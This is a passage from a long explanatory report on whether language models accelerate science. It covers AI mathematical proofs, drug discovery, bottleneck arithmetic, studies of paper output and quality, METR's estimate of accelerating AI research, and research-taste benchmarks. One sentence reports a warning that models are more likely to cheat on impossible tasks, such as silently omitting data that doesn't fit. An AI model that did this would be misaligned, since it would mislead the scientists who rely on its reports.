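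Several people who replied to Demski were unimpressed. If a system makes five guesses and you already know the answer, one of them is quite likely to sound right. If there were ten equally sensible explanations, five random guesses would include the correct one half the time, although a random guesser would rank it first only one time in ten. A more serious objection was that Penadés's team had published a related finding and given it to the system, which would have made the right explanation easier to reach.

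The test shows that Co-Scientist could propose a good hypothesis when experts gave it a well-chosen question and useful background. The team had already made the discovery through its own experiments.

Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University asked Co-Scientist for new ways to treat liver scarring, and it suggested three types of drug that alter how genes are switched on and off. The researchers then tested drugs of these types on small pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. Drugs of two of the types reduced scarring, including one that doctors already prescribe for cancer.

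People chose the disease, asked the question, grew the tissue and measured the scarring. The model narrowed a large number of possible drugs to a few good candidates, which is helpful if each candidate takes weeks to test. But many drugs work in a dish and later fail in patients. Two successes out of three are also too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an experienced liver researcher.

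Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring from the company Insilico Medicine, has got much further. In September 2026 Insilico gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. However, Insilico found the drug mainly with other kinds of AI. One system searched biological data for a protein to block, and another generated molecules that might block it. Rentosertib is therefore good evidence that AI can contribute to medicine, but very weak evidence of how much a biologist would gain from Claude or ChatGPT.

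### Why mathematics came first

The instructions for the rank-30 curve, reproduced in Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, show why mathematics suits AI. They define an elliptic curve and its rank, require a curve with 30 independent points, and specify the format of the answer. Nothing else about the world is relevant. A program can check the points regardless of how the model found them.

Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, gives a similar explanation of the Yang–Mills proof in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. He says the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer line by line. He is less optimistic about a quantum theory of gravity, because physicists still have to choose the right principles before anyone can state a theorem.

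An unreliable model is much more useful when its answers are easy to check. Suppose a model solves a problem in only one of every 1,000 attempts. If a company runs 10,000 independent attempts and checks them all in Lean, it can expect about ten correct proofs, and the chance of getting none is less than one in 10,000. A biologist whose ideas are equally likely to be right may be able to run only ten experiments, which gives her about a 1% chance of testing even one correct idea.

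Even if she could test all 10,000 ideas, some wrong ones would pass by chance. If 5% of them did, she would have about 500 wrong ideas mixed in with the ten correct ones, and would have to find out which were which. Lean doesn't have this problem, since it rejects wrong proofs of the stated theorem. Quick checks also make reinforcement learning easier.

Ecologists often find it hard even to state the problem. Suppose an ecologist wants to know why trout are disappearing from a lake. She has to decide which years matter, and whether she wants an explanation for this lake or for all lakes like it. Warmer water, fishing and a new parasite may each be part of the cause, and each may make the others worse. A language model can list ten plausible explanations in a minute. But she could need several summers to separate the effect of the parasite from that of the heat, and she can't repeat a past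 summer without the parasite. If she never measured the real cause, no program can identify it from her data.

Medical researchers can often state their question precisely. Before a drug trial begins, they write down which patients will take part, what dose they will get and how to measure the result. But they have to test the drug in patients to get the answer. The lead investigator of the rentosertib trial expects approval to take three or four more years, even if everything goes well. A better language model could improve the design of such a trial, but researchers would still have to run it to find out whether the drug works.

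Some laboratory questions fall in between. The drugs in the Stanford study could be tested within weeks using a fairly simple measurement. Language models will probably contribute to work like this sooner than to questions about whole lakes or patients' lifespans.

### From a famous proof to ordinary research

A company's best model solving a famous problem is weak evidence that the model in a scientist's browser can help with her own work, partly because many of the famous results came from models she can't use. The Erdős, Hirsch and elliptic-curve results all came from internal models, as did a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a problem about the difficulty of calculation that had been open since 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* attributes the proof to an internal research version of Claude.

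In at least one important exception, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a commercially available model, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. He is a research mathematician employed by the model's maker, so he was unusually skilled at both the mathematics and using the model.

The gap between internal and public models can close quickly. In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later Fable 5 scored 42, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. Scientists may therefore soon be able to buy something like today's best internal model, if the companies release it.

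Cost is another obstacle. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, with a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Even at a hypothetical price of one dollar per agent-hour, the run would cost $880,000, more than many research grants.

The choice of problem may matter even more, because companies can try many open problems and announce only the ones they solve. If a company tried 1,000 problems and solved 50, it could announce 50 breakthroughs, but a mathematician who brought it one of those problems at random would have had a 5% chance of getting it solved. Outsiders don't know the real success rate because companies don't publish all their failures.

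Scientists have less freedom to choose problems that suit a model. The ecologist needs answers about trout, even if a model would do better on elliptic curves. 4gravitons also warns that a model is more likely to cheat when its task is impossible. Lean would catch a false proof, but an ecologist might not notice that a model had left out the data that didn't fit.

Ordinary research also includes a lot of work that is unlike any famous proof. Pixton estimated his own gain at no more than about 15% in August 2026, the same month that Claude helped break the elliptic-curve record twice.

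The new results can still affect scientists who never use the models. On the same day as the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Hundreds of papers had used this hypothesis to argue that other problems, in fields from databases to computational biology, have no fast solution. Researchers now have to work out which of those arguments still hold, and there may be faster methods for some of these problems than they had thought possible.

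## Has science as a whole become faster or better?

Scientists who write with language models post more papers than they used to, but there is little sign that science as a whole has become faster or better. The largest studies of the literature end in 2024 or 2025, when most scientists probably weren't using agents yet. They also measure papers and words, because nobody has a good way to count discoveries. Predictions of a large acceleration therefore rest mainly on calculations of how much research work the models could take over.

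### Bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a language model could do a share p of the work in a research project, measured in hours, instantly, for free and without mistakes. The researcher would still have to do the remaining 1 − p herself, so she could finish 1/(1 − p) projects in the time one used to take. If the model did 27% of the work, she could finish about 1.37 times as many projects as before. If it did 52%, she could finish about 2.08 times as many.

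Output rises slowly at first and then very fast as more of the work is handed over. Handing over the first half doubles output, and so does going from 90% to 95%, which raises it from 10 to 20 times the original level. Near 100%, output depends almost entirely on the few tasks that a person still has to do.

According to Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the law to a project in which reviewing the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of the time. Making those two tasks 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

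The simple formula leaves out checking, which matters more as the model's share grows. Suppose the researcher spends a quarter as long checking each task the model does as she used to spend doing it herself. If the model's share is 52%, her output is then 1.64 times the old level instead of 2.08. At 93.3%, it is 3.3 times instead of 15, because she spends most of her week checking.

### Anthropic's scenarios

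Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the web version of its study of 207,000 research sessions, includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up research. The scenarios come from an economic model that combines the tasks in each field with estimates of what AI can do.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), if AI with its present abilities were widely adopted, research output would be 1.96 times as high in computing, 2.02 times in statistics and 1.41 times in chemistry. If AI could do every step that isn't physical, output would rise to 15 or 16 times the present level in the most computational fields, and to three or four times in biology, chemistry and materials science.

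The simple formula, run backwards, gives the share of work that AI must take over to reach each output. An output of 2.02 times corresponds to about half of the work in statistics, 1.41 times to 29% of the work in chemistry, and 15 or 16 times to about 93% or 94%. Going from double the output to 16 times therefore requires AI's share to less than double, but AI would have to take over most of the half that statisticians still do themselves, which probably includes the hardest parts to automate.

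The simple formula doesn't reproduce the result for laboratory sciences. Researchers there spend about 40% of their time on physical work, so handing over the other 60% would give 1/0.4, or 2.5 times the output, not three or four. One possible reason is that Anthropic held the research budget constant, not the number of hours. If a technician's hour at the bench costs less than a professor's hour of analysis, physical work might take 40% of the hours but only 30% of the budget, which would give 1/0.3, or 3.3 times the output. Laboratories could also do more of the work they hand over, for example by planning so carefully that they need fewer experiments for each result.

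Radar Digital notes that the scenarios don't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, which probably makes the laboratory figures too high. A biologist who runs three times as many experiments needs roughly three times as many mice and reagents, but her budget hasn't changed. The scenarios also don't fully account for the quality of hypotheses. The result could be higher if better hypotheses reduce wasted experiments, or lower if scientists test many plausible but wrong ones.

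*Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* emphasises that Anthropic presents the numbers as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts. Nobody has observed a doubling in statistics. The scientists in Anthropic's survey were divided about the more extreme scenario. About 40% thought models would be able to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and about 64% by 2035, but 16% thought they never would. Most respondents already used AI, so scientists in general may be more doubtful.

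There is some evidence of movement in that direction. Anthropic rated 73.3% of biology and biomedicine sessions in Claude Science as highly autonomous, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. But a session usually covers one task, not a whole project.

### The other 63% of the week

All these figures exclude the 63.4% of researchers' hours spent on teaching, reviewing and other duties. Whether this matters depends on how researchers use the time AI saves them.

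If a chemist works 40 hours a week and spends 14.6 of them on research, a model that takes over 27% of her research frees almost four hours. If she puts all of that time back into research, her research output rises to 1.37 times the old level. But her department may give her other work, such as a seat on another committee. If she spreads the freed hours over all her duties in the old proportions, she does only 1.11 times as much of each.

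| Share of research handed over | All freed hours go to research | Freed hours spread over all duties |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.37 times | 1.11 times |
| 52% | 2.08 times | 1.24 times |
| 93.3% | 15 times | 1.52 times |

The calculation can also favour AI. If a model halved the time she spends on her other duties, and she could spend the 12.7 hours saved on research, she would have 27.3 hours for research instead of 14.6. She could do almost twice as much research even if the model were useless for chemistry. Help with marking and grant paperwork might therefore do more for science than a somewhat better tool for analysing data.

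A count of hours also leaves out waiting. The chemist can work on something else while her reaction runs overnight or her paper sits with a reviewer, so waiting doesn't necessarily reduce the number of results she produces in a year, but it does delay each one. This matters when one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. Blekhman argues that such delays set the pace of research, and that AI so far shortens almost none of them. Finding scientists willing to review a paper now takes months, and revisions can take years.

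### Why saving time makes polishing more expensive

Bottleneck arithmetic rests on the assumption that researchers will spend the time they save doing more of the same work. In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) asked how researchers would change their habits. One of them, Carl Bergstrom, argued against language models in the debate that Binz and colleagues organised, but here he and his co-authors accept, for the sake of argument, the enthusiasts' assumptions that the models save time, add no errors and cost almost nothing.

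In their mathematical model, every project starts with a discovery phase of length s. The researcher forms a hypothesis, runs experiments and looks at the early data, and by the end of this phase she knows the project's value, v. She can then drop it and start another, or develop it into a paper. Developing it requires a fixed amount of work, a, such as making figures and formatting the manuscript. She can then spend extra time, b, on improvements such as follow-up experiments or a deeper statistical analysis.

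After t = a + b weeks of development, a paper gives her a benefit of v·u(t), where v is the project's possible value and u(t) is the fraction of it she has captured. This fraction stays at zero until the required work is done and then climbs towards 1, with each week adding less than the week before.

She wants the greatest benefit per week over a long career. Duede and colleagues call this rate λ:

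λ = (average benefit per project) / (s + average development time per project)

Both averages include the projects she drops, which bring no benefit and take no development time. λ is also the benefit she could get by spending a week on her other projects, so she should keep improving a paper only until one more week would add less than λ.

The idea comes from biologists who study how animals look for food. A bird should leave a berry bush once it finds berries there more slowly than its average rate across all bushes, counting the time it spends flying between them. If the bushes are close together, it should leave each one earlier, with more berries still on it.

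Suppose an economist's projects are each worth up to 100 points. Discovery and required work together take eight weeks, and each week of polishing after that earns half of the remaining points. She has 50 points after one week of polishing, 75 after two and 87.5 after three. She earns the most per week by stopping after three, with 87.5 points in 11 weeks, or about 8 a week. A fourth week would add only 6.25 points, which is below that average.

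Now a language model cuts the eight weeks to three. If she polishes for two weeks, she earns 75 points in five weeks, or 15 a week. A third week of polishing would add 12.5 points, which used to be a good use of her time, but now she can do better by starting a new paper. She publishes about ten papers a year instead of about five, and each is less thorough.

Duede and colleagues conclude that automating the dull tasks will push researchers to do "more, less well", although people often hope it will leave more time for careful thought. But if the language model speeds up the polishing itself, for instance by running extra robustness checks in minutes, their model predicts more thorough papers. A researcher's time still becomes more valuable in that case, but the value of an hour spent polishing rises even more.

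Whether researchers become more or less selective depends on which phase gets faster. Suppose projects turn out to be worth 100, 40 or 20 points, equally often, and every paper takes the same time to develop:

| | Weeks of discovery | Weeks of development | Projects she publishes | Points per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 4 | 4 | 100 and 40 | 7.0 |
| Faster discovery | 1 | 4 | Only 100 | 14.3 |
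| Faster required work | 4 | 1 | All | 10.7 |

When discovery takes only a week, the 40-point project is no longer worth writing up, because she could look at several new projects in the four weeks that would take. But even the 20-point project is worth publishing when writing up takes only a week.

Faster required work also makes a scientist's time more valuable, which by itself would make her more selective. But a borderline project gets the full time saving, while the value of her time rises by less because she also spends time on discovery and on projects she never publishes. Duede and colleagues prove that, for a borderline project, the saving always outweighs the rise in the value of her time, so she becomes less selective. If the language model speeds up polishing instead, she may become more or less selective.

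Scientists appear from the usage records to ask mostly for help with analysis and writing, and much less often for ideas or data gathering. In this model, that pattern should lead to more published papers from the same number of investigations. Duede and colleagues expect this in fields that depend on fieldwork, where data come slowly. They expect the opposite in some technical fields, where language models can help people quickly find the best projects.

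Writing more papers of lower quality isn't necessarily bad for science. In the example, the economist's weekly output nearly doubles even after adjusting for the lower quality of each paper. The harm comes from effects outside the model. Other people have to review and read ten papers instead of five, and if she skips a check that would have exposed a mistake, others may build on it. The model also assumes that institutions stay the same, but journals could respond by requiring more checks before they accept a paper.

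### More papers, and a weaker sign of quality

Data on papers provide stronger evidence that output has risen than that quality has fallen. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million papers posted on the websites arXiv, SSRN and bioRxiv between January 2018 and June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which covers subjects such as physics, mathematics and computer science. Another 676,000 came from SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities, and 221,000 from bioRxiv, which covers biology.

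The researchers had no record of who used a language model, so they inferred it from the abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, when people had written nearly all of them, and compared the two sets to find which words the model used more often than people did. They then looked for the same pattern in later abstracts and counted an author as an adopter from the first paper in which it was strong enough.

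Finally, they compared how often adopters posted papers before and after that date with how often similar non-adopters did. After adoption, output was 36.2% higher on arXiv, 52.9% higher on bioRxiv and 59.8% higher on SSRN. They left out papers in the core areas of AI research, where a general boom could have distorted the result.

The gains were largest for people who probably find it hardest to write in English. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43.0% more papers on arXiv and about 89% more on the other two sites. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. This makes sense if the models mainly save time on writing. It is also one of the better arguments that adoption caused some of the increase, because general enthusiasm probably wouldn't produce such a large difference between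 language groups.

The true effect may still be much smaller. Detection software can identify an adopter only when she posts a paper, so someone in an unusually productive year is more likely to count as an adopter that year. She might have posted as many papers without the model. People may also start using AI because they have several papers to finish. Kusumegi and colleagues tried many other methods and always found a positive effect, but they don't claim to have shown causation.

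It is harder to test whether the work has become worse than whether there is more of it. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, then checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they did.

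The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, where reviewers had scored every paper. The scores are useful confirmation because they don't depend on how long a journal takes to publish, and many papers in the main sample had only a few months to get through peer review.

Editors have long treated polished writing as a rough sign of careful work, since both take effort. Once anyone can produce it in seconds, it no longer shows effort. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that busy reviewers will then rely more on an author's reputation or university. If they do, scientists outside the best-known institutions could lose some of what they gained from better English.

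The reversal doesn't show that using a language model makes research worse. Authors who edit a model's text heavily often escape detection, so papers with clear signs of AI come disproportionately from authors who edited least. Those authors may also have been less careful with their research. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the same author's papers got better or worse after adoption, which is what Duede and colleagues' prediction is about.

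### Do language models narrow what scientists study?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026) found that scientists who use AI gain more influence individually, while research as a whole concentrates on a narrower range of topics. The paper covers AI tools in general, including machine-learning methods much older than ChatGPT. Such methods work best where large datasets already exist, so they could draw researchers towards well-studied problems even if language models didn't.

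Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of the opposite in what scientists read. They used 246 million views and downloads to compare visits to arXiv papers from Bing and Google before and after Microsoft added a language model to Bing, its search engine, in February 2023. Compared with Google users, Bing users then opened books 26.3% more often and opened newer papers with fewer citations.

Self-selection is less likely to bias this comparison than the one about output, because Bing's users didn't choose the date of the change. The new feature may still have attracted different users. People who adopted language models changed what they cited in a similar way. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and slightly less famous.

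These results are compatible. If physicists read more widely but more of them worked on the same popular problems, their reference lists would become more diverse while the range of problems studied in physics narrowed.

### Few breaks in 2.5 million papers

If language models had transformed science, trends in scientific papers should have changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in about 2.5 million complete papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. They fitted a trend line to the yearly values of each of many characteristics of the papers and tested whether its slope changed in 2022.

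Of 14,484 common words, 796 became much more frequent in scientific writing after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish", while 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then fell. The best known of these, "delve", was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, probably because developers updated their models and authors learned to avoid it. The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics.

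Most of the other trends continued as before. Papers didn't become more repetitive, and the proportion of scientific terms in their vocabulary kept rising. Computer science papers kept converging on a standard structure at about the same rate as in previous years. In most places, teams of co-authors also kept growing as they had before.

Bekkerman and colleagues measured the range of topics by calculating how different the words were in random pairs of papers. The score is 0 for two papers that use the same words in the same proportions and 1 for two that share none. The average score barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it has fallen almost steadily since 2015, as the field concentrated on deep learning, though the decline has slowed slightly in recent years.

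Papers in the health and life sciences became more alike much faster after 2022, but much of the new similarity came from standard passages about licences, data sharing and each author's contribution. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these stock phrases, most of the apparent narrowing disappeared. Such passages could inflate similarity in any study that measures it through text.

They found a few exceptions. Computer science teams in Asia grew faster after 2022, and so did the total number of papers in computer science and physics. Reference lists in the health and life sciences also lengthened more quickly, perhaps because researchers had begun using language models for literature searches. The number of papers in those fields also jumped in 2023, but Bekkerman and colleagues attributed this mainly to recovery from the disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic.

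This is good evidence against a sudden transformation by 2025, but weaker evidence against a modest change. With only three yearly values after 2022, a small change in the trend is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The measure of topics is also rather insensitive. If one paper in ten moved to the same fashionable subject, two papers picked at random would both be about it only 1% of the time, so the average difference between papers would hardly change.

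### Why the findings don't have to conflict

Only authors who adopted language models post 36% to 60% more papers, so the literature as a whole can still look much the same. If 30% of authors adopted them and each posted 36% more, the total would rise by about 11%, assuming adopters had previously written as much as everyone else. That increase would be easy to miss if it were spread over two or three years in a literature that was already growing. Bekkerman and colleagues did see faster growth in computer science and physics.

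The number of papers credited to each author can also grow faster than the total number of papers. Suppose ten researchers each write one paper alone. The next year they work in pairs, and each pair writes two papers. The total is still ten, but each researcher is now credited with two. Bekkerman and colleagues found that teams have been growing in every discipline, so counts of papers per author partly reflect collaboration.

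The disagreement over topics is also less clear-cut than it looks. Hao and colleagues asked how research that uses AI differs from other research, while Bekkerman and colleagues asked whether a whole field changed direction after 2022. AI-assisted research could cover a narrower range of topics without changing the average of a field in which it's still a minority. And if older machine-learning tools had already been narrowing that range for decades, there would be no reason to expect the trend to change in 2022.

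The data also largely reflect tools older than current agents. The papers Kusumegi and colleagues studied end in June 2024, when people mainly used chatbots to improve their writing. Bekkerman and colleagues' data extend to the end of 2025, but research takes a long time to publish. If a biologist spends two years on experiments and her paper then spends nine months in review, a paper published in December 2025 reports work she planned in early 2023. A language model may have helped her write it, but she couldn't have used a current agent to design the experiments. Mathematicians and computer scientists post their work sooner, so any change should show up in their papers first.

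Even with newer data, the text of papers would be an imperfect measure of scientific progress. A paper on how a protein folds can have the same structure, vocabulary and number of references whether its finding is trivial or important, right or wrong. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture settled a problem from 1991, but a count of papers would treat it the same as a routine extension of an old result. Mathematics may therefore have advanced a great deal in 2026 in ways that such studies would barely detect.

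AI could also slow science down. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* describes a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress stayed constant or slowed. It compares attempts to speed up production with adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

The claim that progress has slowed is disputable, because it relies on measures at least as crude as counting papers. But the number of papers has certainly grown, and hardly anybody thinks science advanced 500 times as fast in 2015 as in 1900. Far more people were also doing research in 2015, so part of the gap between the growth in papers and the growth in progress reflects how much harder new discoveries had become. If that difficulty is still what limits progress, writing papers faster will help little.

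Individual gains may not add up to gains for science as a whole, partly because scientists compete for the same attention. If a scientist uses AI to write twice as many papers, she may win a grant that would have gone to someone else, and science gains only if her extra work is better than what the other person would have done. Scientists also share reviewers, so although each has a good reason to submit another paper, the extra submissions make everyone wait longer for review. In its survey of social scientists, Anthropic warned that coding agents could worsen congestion in the scholarly record.

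Liao and colleagues report that 98% of the scientists who responded to OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because they would finish research tasks faster. Scientists can judge well whether their own tasks take less time, but they have much less evidence about whether thousands of colleagues finishing faster will lead to more discoveries.

### AI research may be the exception

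AI research, at least, seems to have accelerated. METR's staff spent months studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that AI abilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

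The range is wide, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate is close to the 1.96 times in Anthropic's scenario for computing, but METR looked at how fast the abilities of AI systems improve, while the scenario is about research output in a whole field. Faster improvement at one company doesn't show that the scenario is right about computer science in general.

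Still, AI research at Anthropic is close to the best case, because few slow steps limit how much language models can speed it up. Its experiments run on computers, and software can score many of the results within hours. The staff can use models that the company hasn't released, and they can build on a colleague's result without waiting for a journal to publish it. A marine biologist who wanted the same doubling would have to speed up her sampling trips, her laboratory work and the growth of the animals she studies.

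## Do benchmark scores predict usefulness in research?

Benchmark scores are a fairly good guide to which of two models does research tasks better, at least when one is much newer than the other, but a poor guide to how much a scientist will gain from either. Developers often cite them as evidence of that gain anyway. OpenAI called its GPT-5.2 models "the world's best models for assisting and accelerating scientists" and cited scores of 93.2% on a set of multiple-choice questions and 40.3% on a set of mathematics problems.

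### From exam questions to research workflows

Science benchmarks differ mainly in how much of a research project the model has to do. The simplest are exams. GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice set that OpenAI cited, has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A typical question might describe a four-step synthesis and list four possible products. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from more than 1,000 contributors and also covers mathematics and the humanities. One published question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

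OpenAI's FrontierScience includes a set of 60 questions, written by 45 scientists, that are more like research. OpenAI expects each to take at least three to five hours. A photochemist might ask how replacing one atom in a dye would change the light it absorbs, and why. Such questions have no single correct answer, so GPT-5 marks the responses on a ten-point scale, as The Decoder reports.

Other benchmarks cover practical steps of research. In CORE-Bench, an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, while in PaperBench it also has to write the code. In ScienceAgentBench, the agent has to write working programs for data analyses taken from published papers. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, includes questions about planning laboratory work, such as which DNA fragments to order for a cloning experiment.

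Terminal-Bench-Science combines several of these steps. Its 70 tasks come from scientists' own work in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences, according to Terminal-Bench, the project that runs it. An agent might have to turn raw telescope images into a table of each star's brightness. Software then checks the result.

The table gives the best scores on five of these tests. The scores for the two exams come from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* and *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, and the Terminal-Bench-Science score comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

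| What the system has to do | Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer expert questions | GPQA Diamond | 96.3% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Answer expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) |
| Solve research-style problems | FrontierScience, research set | 25% | GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 (late 2025) |
| Carry out a research workflow | Terminal-Bench-Science | 74.6% | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
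| Choose experiments | TasteVal | 2.3 times as efficient as experts | Claude Opus 5.5 |

People with PhDs in the relevant subject get 65% on GPQA Diamond, and skilled people from other fields get 34% even with access to the web. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than these experts, but that doesn't make it more help to a chemist than another chemist would be. Scores fall quickly as the tasks become more like research. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 got 77% on FrontierScience's olympiad questions, which have short answers, and only 25% on its research set.

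### A test of choosing experiments

Schwartz complained that models lack taste, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure part of it. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their eight tasks, drawn from AI research, test experiment design and interpretation but not the choice of problem. They keep these tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published a similar one that they did not use.

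In that task, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts new text, with every language counting equally. The pages include 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An obvious first experiment is to give each language the same share, about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. Later experiments could test whether the model learns more from fewer repeats, or from pages without menus and cookie notices.

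A good programmer could do well on such a task with mediocre ideas, so Jaffe and Sherburn separated programming from coming up with ideas. The tested model could only describe experiments in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, within a total of 120 hours.

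Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts worked with the same coding agent and limits as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best attempt.

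The measure of efficiency is called the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (computing hours the expert needed to reach a score) / (computing hours the model needed to reach the same score)

The comparison uses the final score of the expert or the model, whichever did worse. If the expert finishes with 100 points after 40 hours and the model reaches 100 points after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes with 70 points after 40 hours and the expert had reached 70 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Each model made six attempts at each task. Jaffe and Sherburn combined the results with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task cancels out a multiplier of 0.25 on another.

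Comparing a model directly with experts is not very informative when the model is far better or far worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared recent models with Claude Opus 5.0, then multiplied the result by Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts. For example, if Opus 5.0 were 1.15 times as efficient as the experts, a model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 would get a multiplier of 2.3.

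Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers often differed greatly between them. Opus 5.5 is therefore probably more efficient than good human researchers at tasks like these, but its true multiplier could easily be much closer to 1.

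The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both can be true because progress on a task slows down as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert has 80 points after 10 hours, 90 after 20 and 100 after 40, and a model is always 10 points ahead. The model reaches 100 points in 20 hours instead of 40, so its multiplier is 2, but its score of 110 after 40 hours is only 10% higher than the expert's.

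### Would the result hold in other sciences?

TasteVal's tasks are unusually convenient. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, the results contain little noise, and somebody else has already decided what counts as success. A microbiologist might wait two weeks for each experiment and then be unsure what the result means. Choosing experiments well matters more to her than to an AI researcher because she can run so few. But a model that does well after many quick rounds of feedback might do much worse with only five slow ones.

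Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. The best human experts started by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Skipping this check does little harm when the noise is low, but it would probably matter more in her laboratory, because cell cultures vary a great deal. She could spend months following up a result that was due to chance.

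They also made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model did not know how its work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts did only the normal versions, so they might also have been less efficient on the messy ones. Still, most scientists have to work out for themselves how to measure progress, so the messy versions are a better guide to how a model would do in their fields.

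Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 submissions, none of which contained a component new to the literature. They suggest that progress could slow if it comes to depend on new ideas. But the human experts' submissions had no new components either. Most were new combinations of known methods. The lack of new components may reflect what anyone can do in 40 hours of computing more than a difference between people and models.

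Anthropic's benchmark TASTE tests the judgement of research ideas more directly. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, so a model could lose points for preferring a proposal that many researchers also like. TASTE also can't show whether the preferred proposal would have led to better results, whereas TasteVal measures the results of experiments that people ran.

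### Good answers and failed projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) directly compared the two kinds of score in four other sciences: biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The researchers split real research projects into 43 typical steps, such as working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum, and collected 1,125 questions about those steps. The best models scored between 60% and 75%, depending on the science, compared with 86% for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond.

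The averages covered large differences between types of question. GPT-5 got 85% on questions about retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to ingredients a chemist could make it from. It got 23% on working out structures from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, which many chemists do every week. A chemist would have learned little from its chemistry average about whether GPT-5 could help her.

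Song and colleagues then gave models eight whole projects. In each, a model proposed hypotheses, software tested them by calculation or simulation, and a fixed rule kept the most promising ones. The model saw the results and proposed better hypotheses, often over many rounds.

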